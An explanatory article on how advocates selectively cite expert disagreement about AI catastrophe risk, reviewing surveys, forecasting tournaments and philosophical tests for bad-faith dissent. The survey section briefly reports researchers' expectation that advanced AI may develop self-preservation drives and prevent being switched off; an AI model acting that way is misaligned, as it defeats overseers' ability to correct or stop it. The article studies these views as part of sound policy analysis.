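# Strategic use of expert disagreement in AI risk policy

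## What strategic use of expert disagreement means

Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about how likely the technology is to cause a catastrophe. Some put the chance near zero and others near certainty. Strategic use of expert disagreement means drawing selectively on such a range of opinion to bring about a policy. People can do this to delay AI regulation or to justify it.

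Suppose a legislator has to vote on a bill to license the most powerful AI systems, and researchers have asked several hundred AI specialists how likely AI is to cause human extinction. An industry lobbyist tells her that half of the specialists put the chance at 5% or less. A campaigner then tells her that more than a third put it at 10% or more. The numbers are imaginary, but both statements could easily be true of the same survey. Each cites a different part of the *expert distribution*, the full set of answers that a group of experts gives to one question, from lowest to highest. She will probably vote against the bill if she hears only the lobbyist and for it if she hears only the campaigner.

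Expert opinion reaches the legislator's vote in several steps. Someone asks experts a question, someone summarizes their answers, usually as a mean or a median, and someone chooses which part of the answers or the summary to pass on. The legislator forms a belief from what reaches her, then applies a rule, written or unwritten, that turns the belief into a decision. That rule matters as much as the selection of what she sees. If her unwritten rule is to act once the experts agree, the lobbyist can show her the whole spread of answers without selecting any number. The campaigner needs only one name if her rule is to act whenever a serious expert expects disaster.

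*Cherry-picking* is reporting the evidence or opinion that favours one's side and leaving out the rest. Everything reported can be true, and the science behind it can be sound. *Understanding Civility*, a work on the ethics of public argument, treats it as a fault for policymakers to select sound findings for partisan reasons without acknowledging the alternatives.

### Skepticism and alarm as political tools

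In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, distinguished two kinds of doubt about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. Intellectual skepticism aims to understand the question better. Politicized skepticism is doubt that someone expresses in public to achieve something else, such as avoiding regulation. Baum took no position on whether the doubters were right. He granted that one statement can serve both aims. This is the main weakness of the distinction, because it depends on the speaker's purpose and a listener has only the words to judge by.

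Baum expected AI to attract politicized skepticism partly because large companies were the likely builders of superintelligence, and regulation could cost them a great deal. The tobacco industry had already shown how a profitable business can resist regulation by insisting that the science is unsettled. Baum thought the tactic might work even better for AI because the people who understand the technology best are the people who build it, as if tobacco agronomists had been in charge of studying the crop's link to cancer. Many computer scientists were also sincere skeptics, because earlier inflated promises had led to "AI winters", periods when interest and funding collapsed, and they did not want another. Sincere skeptics with no industry money are persuasive, and other people can quote them for ends they do not share. Baum also doubted that experts would come to agree, because forecasts of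 superintelligence rest on ideas about what intelligence is, while climate projections rest on fairly simple physics.

Baum found no campaign to promote skepticism about superintelligence in 2018. Skeptics were not buying advertisements, and they mostly did not attack the scholars who worried about it. When the computer scientist Oren Etzioni published an article with a quotation that compared the philosopher Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump, he added an apology. Some researchers appeared to play down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation and funding, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute saw "hints" of politicized skepticism at technology companies. Baum also observed that such industry campaigns generally appear only when profits are at stake, so their absence in 2018 is weak evidence about any later year.

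Baum's definition can apply to claims that play up a risk as well as claims that play it down. Politicized alarm is a public warning meant to achieve something other than better understanding, such as passing a law or raising money. Baum suggested that AI companies might voice concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their green credentials.

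Public health provides an example of research being used to raise alarm. Siegel (2007), in *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects*, checked what anti-smoking groups were telling the public about brief exposure to secondhand smoke. Siegel himself had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities. In 2006 the group Action on Smoking and Health, arguing for outdoor bans, announced that 30 minutes of drifting smoke can raise a nonsmoker's risk of a fatal heart attack to that of a smoker. It cited the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had described an experiment in which the function of nonsmokers' artery lining changed about as much as it does in smokers. The same experiment found no change in resting blood flow to the heart, which the group left out. Siegel pointed out that a single high-fat meal also disturbs the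 artery lining for up to four hours. Years of exposure do cause heart disease, so the danger was real, but on the evidence of 2007 the campaigners exaggerated it by cherry-picking from a single study.

### Motive and conduct

An outsider who wants to tell strategic use from honest argument can look at motive, at conduct or at effect.

The best evidence of motive is an internal document that contradicts a public statement, because the contradiction leaves little room for an innocent explanation. Baum mentions ExxonMobil, whose scientists confirmed the science of climate change while the company publicly professed doubt about it. Without such documents the motive test is weak, as the philosophers Biddle and Leuschner (2015) show in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*. They discuss the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes much regulation, which offered $10,000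 to scientists who produced results contradicting a report of the United Nations climate panel, the IPCC. Scientists routinely set out to obtain a particular result, and science often benefits when they do, so the offer is hard to condemn on that ground even though it looks like an attempt to buy findings. A desire for money or fame can also be useful, because it pushes researchers into work that others neglect. Only a purely political or commercial motive would discredit the research, but outsiders can rarely prove one, and some climate skeptics believe what they say.

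Conduct is easier to observe. The sign to look for is a double standard, in which a person demands strong proof of unwelcome findings but accepts welcome ones on much less. The clearest example in Biddle and Leuschner's paper is research on bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that resembles the hormone estrogen. Among studies of low doses, 90% of those funded by government found a link to harm, and none of those funded by industry did. Some of the industry studies had used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to estrogen, although experts convened by the US National Toxicology Program had called for animals that respond to the kind of substance under test. The philosopher Boaz Miller gives a cruder example in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* In 2001 an industry researcher fed ladybugs corn that carried an engineered toxin, and nearly all of them were dead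 after eight days. In a later experiment the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe for ladybugs.

People without a commercial interest also do this. *Inconvenient truth and inductive risk in Covid-19 science* points to health experts who played down the value of masks to save supplies for hospital staff, and to scientists who dismissed a laboratory origin of the virus out of concern about xenophobia. The article argues that in both cases experts plausibly shifted their standard of evidence according to how convenient the claim was. For AI, the test would identify a commentator who dismisses surveys of researchers as guesswork when the answers are frightening but cites them when the answers are mild, as well as an advocate who does the reverse.

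### How much evidence is enough

The conduct test needs some standard of proof to hold people to, and standards of proof depend partly on values because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. The philosopher Carl Hempel called the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Someone judging whether a chemical is harmful can err by accepting the claim when it is false (a false positive) or rejecting it when it is true (a false negative). With a given experiment, reducing one type of error increases the other. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that we should want far stronger evidence that a drug has no serious side effects than that a batch of belt buckles is sound, because a mistake about the drug is worse.

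How probable danger must be to justify restricting a technology depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the technology is dangerous, *U* the loss from wrongly leaving it alone, and *O* the loss from wrongly restricting it. Restriction has the lower expected loss when *pU* > (1 − *p*)*O*, or equivalently when *p* > *O*/(*O* + *U*). If wrongly leaving the technology alone is nine times as bad as wrongly restricting it, the threshold for action is 10%. If wrongly restricting it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%. Two legislators can therefore accept the same estimate of 15% and vote in opposite ways without either having misread the experts.

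Hempel placed this weighing at the end of research, where a scientist accepts or rejects a theory. In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found it in the laboratory too, before any policymaker sees a result. Her main case is a cancer study of dioxin that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. Pathologists examined the liver slides from its female rats three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. They counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides. In 1990 the seven pathologists resorted to voting and counted four votes out of seven as a consensus. Their reading led Maine to relax its dioxin regulation. A pathologist who treats every doubtful growth as harmless will miss some cancers, which leads to too little regulation, while treating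 them all as cancer means reporting some that are not there, which leads to too much. Larger studies would reduce both errors, but even a two-year study of 200 rats cost roughly $3 million.

People who demand more evidence before regulating are making a judgement about whose losses matter more, and so are people who demand action on the evidence already available. Making that judgement does not make either demand dishonest.

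MacGillivray (2019), a critic of Douglas, argues that risk assessors should aim only to describe reality correctly, and that value judgements belong in a structured decision analysis rather than informally inside the assessment. According to *A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk*, the argument gives individual scientists a job they should not have, that of framing social decisions and assessing their full range of consequences. *Inductive Risk*, an overview of the debate, explains that the argument also has less force where an expert can withhold judgement. Surveys of AI researchers come close to that situation, because a researcher who answers "5%" has neither accepted nor rejected the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe. Most of the weighing of errors then falls to whoever decides what a 5% chance warrants. At that stage the disagreement between Douglas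 and MacGillivray matters little, since both want value judgements made explicit.

### Judging dissent by its effect

Biddle and Leuschner build their own test on inductive risk. It concerns effect: whether dissent from a hypothesis slows the growth of knowledge. They expect that it will, as society is now organised, when four conditions hold together:

- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
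- The dissenting research violates an established scientific standard.
- The research avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public. In other words, it guards against wrongly blaming a product and accepts a greater danger of wrongly clearing it.
- The two risks fall largely on different parties.

Dissent of this kind wastes scientists' time. In 2005 the US congressman Joe Barton demanded that the climatologist Michael Mann disclose his funding sources, computer code and research history, and Mann had to find a lawyer. Barton was relying on a newspaper article about a critique that climate scientists had dismissed. Dissent may also frighten scientists into softer conclusions, though the evidence for this is thinner. IPCC reports have underestimated sea level rise, but fear of attack is one of several possible explanations, and Biddle and Leuschner call for further investigation.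 They contrast climate science with relativity. Somebody who attacks Einstein's account of simultaneity with shoddy methods is doing bad science, but no legislature will summon physicists to answer him, so the attack hardly harms knowledge. *On epistemically detrimental dissent* argues that political agendas and severe consequences only facilitate harmful dissent, and that skewed research together with effective publicity produces it.

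The test fits AI badly. Toxicologists have conventions about which rats to use, but people who forecast an unprecedented catastrophe have few conventions for a dissenter to violate. The test is also one-sided. Its third condition refers to research that spares producers, so a false alarm about a harmless product could never meet it, however much damage the alarm did. Applying the test to alarms would require rewording the condition to cover anyone who avoids errors that would harm their own side by risking errors that would harm others.

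### Why tests for bad faith misfire

In *The Fight against Doubt* (2018), Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann reject the search for a test of bad dissent, arguing that any criterion that identifies it will also exclude some dissent that science needs. Katherine Furman, in her review of the book, gives their example of a rule against financial interests. It would disqualify Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety with investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, a former chair of the IPCC with investments in alternative energy. Biddle and Leuschner's conditions also miss obvious targets, such as people who deny that HIV causes AIDS or that childhood vaccines are safe. These people are working against the interests of drug companies, so their dissent does not spare producers. And the dispute is often about whether someone has broken a scientific standard,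 since one group sees a signal where another sees noise. In *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?* (2014), Intemann and de Melo-Martín had already rejected the criteria that dissenters must respond to criticism and that they must share some standards with their opponents.

Their deeper worry is about honest critics. *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* calls the targeting of dissent "misguided and dangerous", and Siegel gives an example from his own experience. He writes that after he questioned the 30-minute claim, fellow campaigners accused him of taking tobacco money, he was expelled from an email list on tobacco policy, and nobody answered his scientific argument. This is only his side of the dispute. Something milder may be happening in AI policy. In Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, an artist who works with AI glitches recalls policy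 discussions in which people who raised doubts about the technology apologised for sounding like skeptics.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann would put the effort into building trust instead. President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa listened to scientists who denied that HIV causes AIDS because he suspected mainstream researchers of racism, and the policy that followed led to 330,000 avoidable deaths. They say the dissenters would not have mattered if he had trusted the mainstream researchers. The case can also support the opposite conclusion, because trust takes years to build and the dissenters were already advising a president. Leuschner, in *Is it appropriate to ‘target’ inappropriate dissent?*, accepts the worry about honest critics but insists that somebody has to expose *manufactured doubt*, which is uncertainty that an interested party promotes or pays for to delay action.

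Others have tried to repair the test. Paetkau (2024), in *Inductive risk and epistemically detrimental dissent in policy-relevant science*, would treat the four conditions as matters of degree and weigh them together. Miller drops the reference to producers and asks whether the dissent spreads the risks of error fairly, whether it came from a politically legitimate process, and whether its standard of evidence could in principle have allowed either result. When the two sides predict opposite risks, he relies on the view best explained by knowledge, typically a consensus that draws on several kinds of evidence and is shared by people with different politics and employers. No such consensus exists on the chance of an AI catastrophe. These repairs probably make the test more accurate, but they also make it harder to administer, because a regulator's ruling on fairness, or on degrees of departure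 from a standard, gives every losing party something to contest.

It therefore seems better to have rules that work without anyone judging motives. A *decision rule* states in advance which findings lead to which regulatory action. For instance, a law might require developers to admit outside testers if the median estimate of a standing expert panel reaches 5%. The lobbyist and the campaigner could still quote their preferred parts of the distribution, but this wouldn't change the median. The philosopher Kirstin Borgerson, whose argument Miller reports, also expects interested parties to have less reason to manufacture doubt once people separate the certainty needed for action from the certainty needed for knowledge, because an open question no longer guarantees delay. They would have more reason to fight over the rule itself, including who sits on the panel, how the question is worded and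 why the threshold is 5% instead of 20%.

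## How far experts disagree about AI risk

Differences in question wording and in who was asked explain much, but not all, of the spread in estimates of AI risk. In 2023, AI researchers' answers to a single question about human extinction ranged from 0% to 100%. The remaining disagreement is about how advanced AI will behave, and no forecasting record has settled it so far.

### The main surveys

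The largest survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023 it invited about 20,000 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before, and offered them $50 to take part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people replied, or 15% of those the invitation reached. The invitation was vague about the subject to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views, and later checks found no large bias in who took part. A journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues followed in 2025.

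A randomly chosen 1,321 of these researchers estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or "similarly permanent and severe ...". The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. Julian Kauk, a researcher at the University of Jena, went back to the raw data and reported in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

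Many of the researchers were also individually uncertain. When asked about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Nearly half of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts and *superforecasters* (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions), who tried to change each other's minds. One question was the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports a median estimate of 3% among AI experts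 and 0.38% among superforecasters. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48, so the experts differed more among themselves than their median differed from the superforecasters'.

The institute's newer project, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), regularly surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. Experts gave one answer for a world in which AI progresses slowly until 2030 and remains a capable assistant, and another for a world of rapid progress in which it matches or surpasses the best humans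 at mental and physical work. The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

| Source | Who answered | Event | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment through AI advances | No limit | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues | 655 AI researchers | The same | Next 100 years | 5% |
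| Grace and colleagues | 661 AI researchers | The same outcome, because humans cannot control advanced AI | No limit | 10% |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, on the 2022 tournament | AI experts | Extinction through AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, on the 2022 tournament | Superforecasters | Extinction through AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Experts, assuming slow progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | 2% |
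| Forecasting Research Institute | Experts, assuming rapid progress | The same | By 2100 | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Experts | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | By 2050 | 62% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Superforecasters | The same | By 2050 | 70% |

The two groups largely agree about the smaller event. Superforecasters, who in 2022 were much less worried about extinction than the other group, are slightly more worried about this event. The public's median was only 35%. Legislators could pass a law aimed at accidents of that size without first settling the disagreement about extinction. These figures are medians, however, and individual experts may still disagree widely.

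### Different questions

Studies of AI risk set different thresholds for a "catastrophe". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports on 272 international experts who rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. According to *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the study, an outcome was catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts put the chance of such an outcome within five years above 10%. The panel, a separate group of experts, was asked about the deaths of a tenth of humanity by 2030 and put the chance at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Reporting both results as "the chance of an AI catastrophe by about 2030" would make the two groups seem to disagree sharply. They may not disagree at all,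 since a loss of $100 billion is enough for a catastrophe in Noetel's study but only for the smaller "harm event" in the panel's.

Estimates also depend on the time horizon. If AI progresses rapidly, the panel's median probability that a tenth of humanity dies rises from 1% by 2030 to 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If progress is slow, the 2050 and 2100 figures are 1% and 2%, a fifth as high. Two experts who agree about how dangerous each kind of AI would be can still give very different overall estimates because they expect different kinds of AI.

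Forecasters who expect governments to step in before things go badly wrong will give low numbers partly for that reason, though this assumption usually goes unstated. Some of the panel's members, for example, expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Quoting their low estimates as grounds for having no such rules would be circular. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes the same point with asteroids. If we were sure to deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but that would be a poor reason for not deflecting one. The risk without human intervention is easy to work out for asteroids, but for AI it is hard to say what "no intervention" means, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them sell.

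Small changes in a question's wording can make experts' estimates inconsistent. Grace and colleagues' survey asked some researchers how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and others how likely this was to result from humans losing control of AI. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because losing control is one of the ways AI advances could cause that outcome. Yet researchers who answered the narrower question gave a median of 10%, against 5% for the broader one, and a mean of 19.4%, against 16.2%. The versions were assigned at random, so the groups probably did not differ much to begin with. The more specific story probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Adding a 100-year limit to the broader question left the median at 5% and lowered the mean only to 14.4%.

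Grace and colleagues mention a far more extreme case, reported by the organisers of the 2022 tournament, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. Those who first saw the odds of other unlikely events gave much lower estimates. AI researchers are used to working with probabilities and might answer more consistently, but nobody should read much into the difference between a survey median of 5% and one of 10%.

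### Different respondents

In the 2023 survey, estimates differed modestly by respondents' backgrounds. Academics and people in industry both gave a median of 5% for extinction. The median was 10% among researchers who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who took theirs in Europe or North America. It was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the subject and 5% among those who had thought about it little. The 2024 preprint also reports that 71% of those who had thought a lot put more than 10% on an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The 71% figure is hard to reconcile with the median of 5% that the same paper gives for both groups on that outcome, so it is best not cited.

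Grace and colleagues warn that worrying about AI risk may lead people to think more about it, since worried people have more reason to do so. The greater worry among those who have thought more about the subject therefore doesn't by itself show that thinking about it makes people worry, or that those who have thought most are the ones to trust.

A self-selected audience can shift the estimate much more than any of these differences. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the talk. The question was the general one from the 2023 survey, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.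 The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their answers and none raised them. People who attend a talk on a book with that title are an unusual group, and the added instruction probably raised their answers too, so the result is weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

Selection can also bias professional samples, in either direction. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI researchers overestimate the risk, because the belief that AI can change the world draws people into the field. Kestin and Soares point out that people who choose to build a technology may also tend to underestimate its dangers. Both effects seem plausible, and the surveys cannot show which is larger.

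### Different pictures of AI

Some of the disagreement remains when everyone answers the same question about the same period. After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them work on the question jointly. According to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned group, all specialists, put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The organisers had picked people who disagreed, so the gap does not measure how divided experts are in general, but differences in wording cannot explain a factor of more than 150. Argument does not seem to close such gaps either. Few people changed their minds during the tournament, although the organisers paid participants for persuading others. Participants also disagreed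 less about near-term developments in AI than about its risks, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics, on nine statements about advanced AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster.) Their answers fell into two clusters. In the first, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool", people who expect future AI to have no goals of its own also tend to think that we can switch it off if it misbehaves and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. In the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people expect sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and they want safety research to have priority.

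The sample was divided on these points. Of the respondents, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals, 35% agreed that we can always turn them off, and 51% expected drives towards self-preservation to emerge. Believing that the off switch will always work leads almost automatically to a very low estimate of the probability of extinction, while expecting an AI to foresee the switch and prevent its use leads to a high one. People's estimates differ because they disagree about what kind of thing an advanced AI will be, and another survey of probabilities will not resolve that disagreement.

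The clusters are looser than their names suggest. They are sets of beliefs that tend to go together, with correlations as low as 0.25, and many people hold some of each. For example, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The survey is also small. Only 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of whom had been through the same fellowship programme.

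Field also found that the least worried respondents knew least about the theory of AI safety. About 63% of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only its name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that explaining such concepts better should come first. That may help, but people who find the theory unconvincing have little reason to study it. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so either side could use the survey to call the other ignorant.

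### Why track records do not settle it

One way to choose between two groups of forecasters is to check whose past predictions were more accurate. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those outcomes with the predictions.

Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Across four outcomes, this one and the results of three standard tests of AI systems, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. These results alone do not show that the people who worry more about AI also understand it better.

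Over all 38 questions, however, which also covered energy, climate technology and weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and the small difference between them could be due to chance. More importantly, the institute found almost no correlation between how accurate participants had been and how much long-term risk they expected. Neither group beat the simple rule of extending the current trend, and such a rule cannot predict an unprecedented event.

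In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who relied on these estimates should prefer the superforecasters' lower ones, because past research had found domain experts to be worse forecasters. The results of this tournament weaken that common argument, because the domain experts forecast better than the superforecasters on the questions about AI.

The errors about AI progress may also affect estimates of risk, regardless of who forecasts best. Members of the 2026 panel said that risk would be about five times as high in a world of rapid progress. If forecasters keep underestimating the speed of progress, they are probably giving that world too little weight, which would make their overall estimates of risk too low by their own reasoning. They underestimated it again in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*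 reports that the median expert on the panel expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, the set was small, and GPT-5.2 had solved five problems, according to a reader's comment. Fast progress on programming tests also falls short of the rapid-progress world, in which AI matches the best humans at everything.

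For very rare events, track records have a deeper problem, which is that even a long one may not reveal that a forecaster exaggerates the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor explain this with a thought experiment. Suppose that forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below a floor *ε*, say 1%, and so exaggerates the chance of any event less likely than that. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only a fraction *ε* of the questions. Averaged over all questions, F's advantage is of the order of *ε*² under the logarithmic score and *ε*³ under the Brier score, two standard ways of scoring probability forecasts. Luck gives each forecaster's scores a variance of about 0.1. For luck to average out to less than F's advantage, the number of forecasts has to be of the order of 1/*ε*⁴ under the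 logarithmic score and 1/*ε*⁶ under the Brier score. With *ε* at 1%, that is a hundred million forecasts for the first and a trillion for the second.

Those totals assume that F and G answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out and about a hundred thousand questions are enough under either score, which is still far more than the 38 the tournament has resolved. The logarithmic score also has no limit on the penalty for the opposite mistake, so a forecaster who says 0% for something that then happens can never recover. Forecasters who are unsure and care about their score therefore have a reason to choose the upper end of their range.

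### Whether the numbers mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, conclude that governments should not base policy on these estimates. They see three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a skeptic. One is to count similar cases, as an insurer does with drivers in the same city, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. Another is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a devastating asteroid because they know how the size of asteroids relates to their frequency and can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts. There is no such model for the inventions and political decisions that AI risk depends on. The third is to ask others to trust the forecaster's personal judgement because of a good record, but a record of predicting elections or benchmark scores is weak evidence that someone can predict extinction.

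Their argument is partly about legitimacy. They say that a government that restricts what people may do, for instance by forbidding companies to release AI models openly, owes those people reasons, and that an estimate nobody can explain does not count as one. Because they place the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction, they examine at length why the estimates might be too high and discuss why they might be too low only in a footnote. They favour policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible, and they think that forecasts of nearer and better-defined things, such as AI's effects on jobs, can be useful.

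A reader's reply below the essay objects that uncertainty about the risk also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they know this if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader accepts that good policies should make sense if the risk is tiny, but asks why they should not also have to make sense if it is large. This seems right, because a decision to leave a technology alone also assumes that the risk is below some threshold for action. Narayanan and Kapoor have a rough scale of their own. When the head of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself an optimist with an estimate of 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which puts their limit for optimism near 0.015%.

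*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends putting numbers on such beliefs because people can then be held to account for them. Words like "serious" and "remote" can mean almost anything, while a record of probabilities shows over time who predicts AI progress well. The paper presents forecasts as a complement to scenario planning. Its argument is good for forecasts about the next few years but weaker for estimates of extinction, because the tournament has so far found no link between forecasters' accuracy and their views on extinction risk. Grace and colleagues defend their survey more modestly. They grant that the answers are unreliable, but argue that everyone has to rely on guesses about AI's future and that researchers who know the technology are among the best placed to make informed ones.

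The critique is strongest against a rule that depends on a precise figure, such as one that treats 4% and 6% differently, because rewording a survey question can move the median answer by more than two percentage points. It is a weaker reason to ignore the estimates altogether. Most of the researchers in the 2023 survey, some of whom build these systems, thought the chance of extinction or something like it was at least 5%. Their answers still show what informed people think, even if none of them could derive the number.

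Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that estimates might converge without any new evidence, because once someone has published a median, later forecasters can start from it and adjust a little. Something similar may already have happened in language models. In November 2026 Kauk put the general question from the 2023 survey to 241 models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The answers from researchers in the 2023 survey varied five times as much. Newer models' answers were closer together than older models', and 88% of the answers gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

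Counting these as 241 more expert opinions would be a mistake, because the models were trained on much the same human writing. That writing probably included the published surveys, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to polls, experts or forecasters. Estimates rose with the models' price, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This might mean that more capable systems have some information about their own abilities, but Kauk considers the evidence too weak to show it. He warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans. A legislator's assistant who asked five chatbots about the risk would probably get five answers near 10%, and could easily mistake them for five independent opinions.

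## How selection changes what policymakers believe

An advocate who cherry-picks can mislead even policymakers who reason correctly from the evidence they receive. How misled they are depends largely on whether they know how much the advocate left out.

### Ten experts and one rule

Suppose ten experts estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next hundred years. Their answers, in per cent, are 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80. The mean is 16.0% and the median is 4%. The geometric mean (the tenth root of their product) is 2.3%. Without the highest and lowest answers, the ordinary mean is 9.95%.

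A legislator has to vote on a safety rule that costs 1 unit, say a billion dollars. The rule would cut the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth, for example from 20% to 18%, and the catastrophe would cost 100 units. If the chance without the rule is *p*, the rule prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × *p* × 100 = 10*p* units. This is more than the rule costs when *p* is above 10%.

Using the mean of the ten experts' answers, the rule prevents an expected loss of 1.6 units, and the legislator should vote for it. Using the median, it prevents 0.4 units, less than half its cost, and she should vote against it. Without the two extreme answers, the mean is 0.995 units, just under the cost, so she should still vote against it. The mean is a reasonable choice if she thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, and the median is reasonable if she suspects that the extreme answers are careless.

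An advocate who wants to sway her vote can choose much more than the statistic:

| Choice | To make the risk look small | To make the risk look large |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic | "The median expert says 4%." | "The experts' average is 16%." |
| Cut-off | "Six in ten say 5% or less." | "Four in ten say at least 10%." |
| Question | Ask only about human extinction | Ask about any disaster that kills 50 people |
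| Time horizon | "About 1 in 2,500 a year." | "1 in 25 over the next century." |
| Who counts as an expert | Leave out the person who said 80%, and the mean falls to 8.8% | Leave out the two lowest answers, and the mean rises to 19.9% |
| Witness | Invite the expert who said 0.01% | Invite the expert who said 80% |
| "No consensus" | "The experts differ by a factor of 8,000, so it is too early to act." | "The experts cannot agree that this is safe, so we must act." |

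If the danger is equally great every year, a 4% chance over a century is the same estimate as about 0.04% a year, which sounds negligible. The wording of the question also matters, as it did in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

Selection is harder to recognise when it consists of deciding who counts as an expert, because there are respectable reasons to leave people out. Perhaps the person who said 80% has never trained an AI model, and the two who gave the lowest estimates have never read the arguments about loss of control. But leaving out just the person who said 80% is enough to make the mean count against the rule.

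A hearing has room for only a few witnesses, so a committee that wants balance may invite the experts with the lowest and highest estimates on the panel, 0.01% and 80%. A legislator who averages the two gets about 40%, although eight of the ten experts gave a lower figure. Quoting the median of each half of the panel, 0.5% and 20%, would be just as balanced and much more representative.

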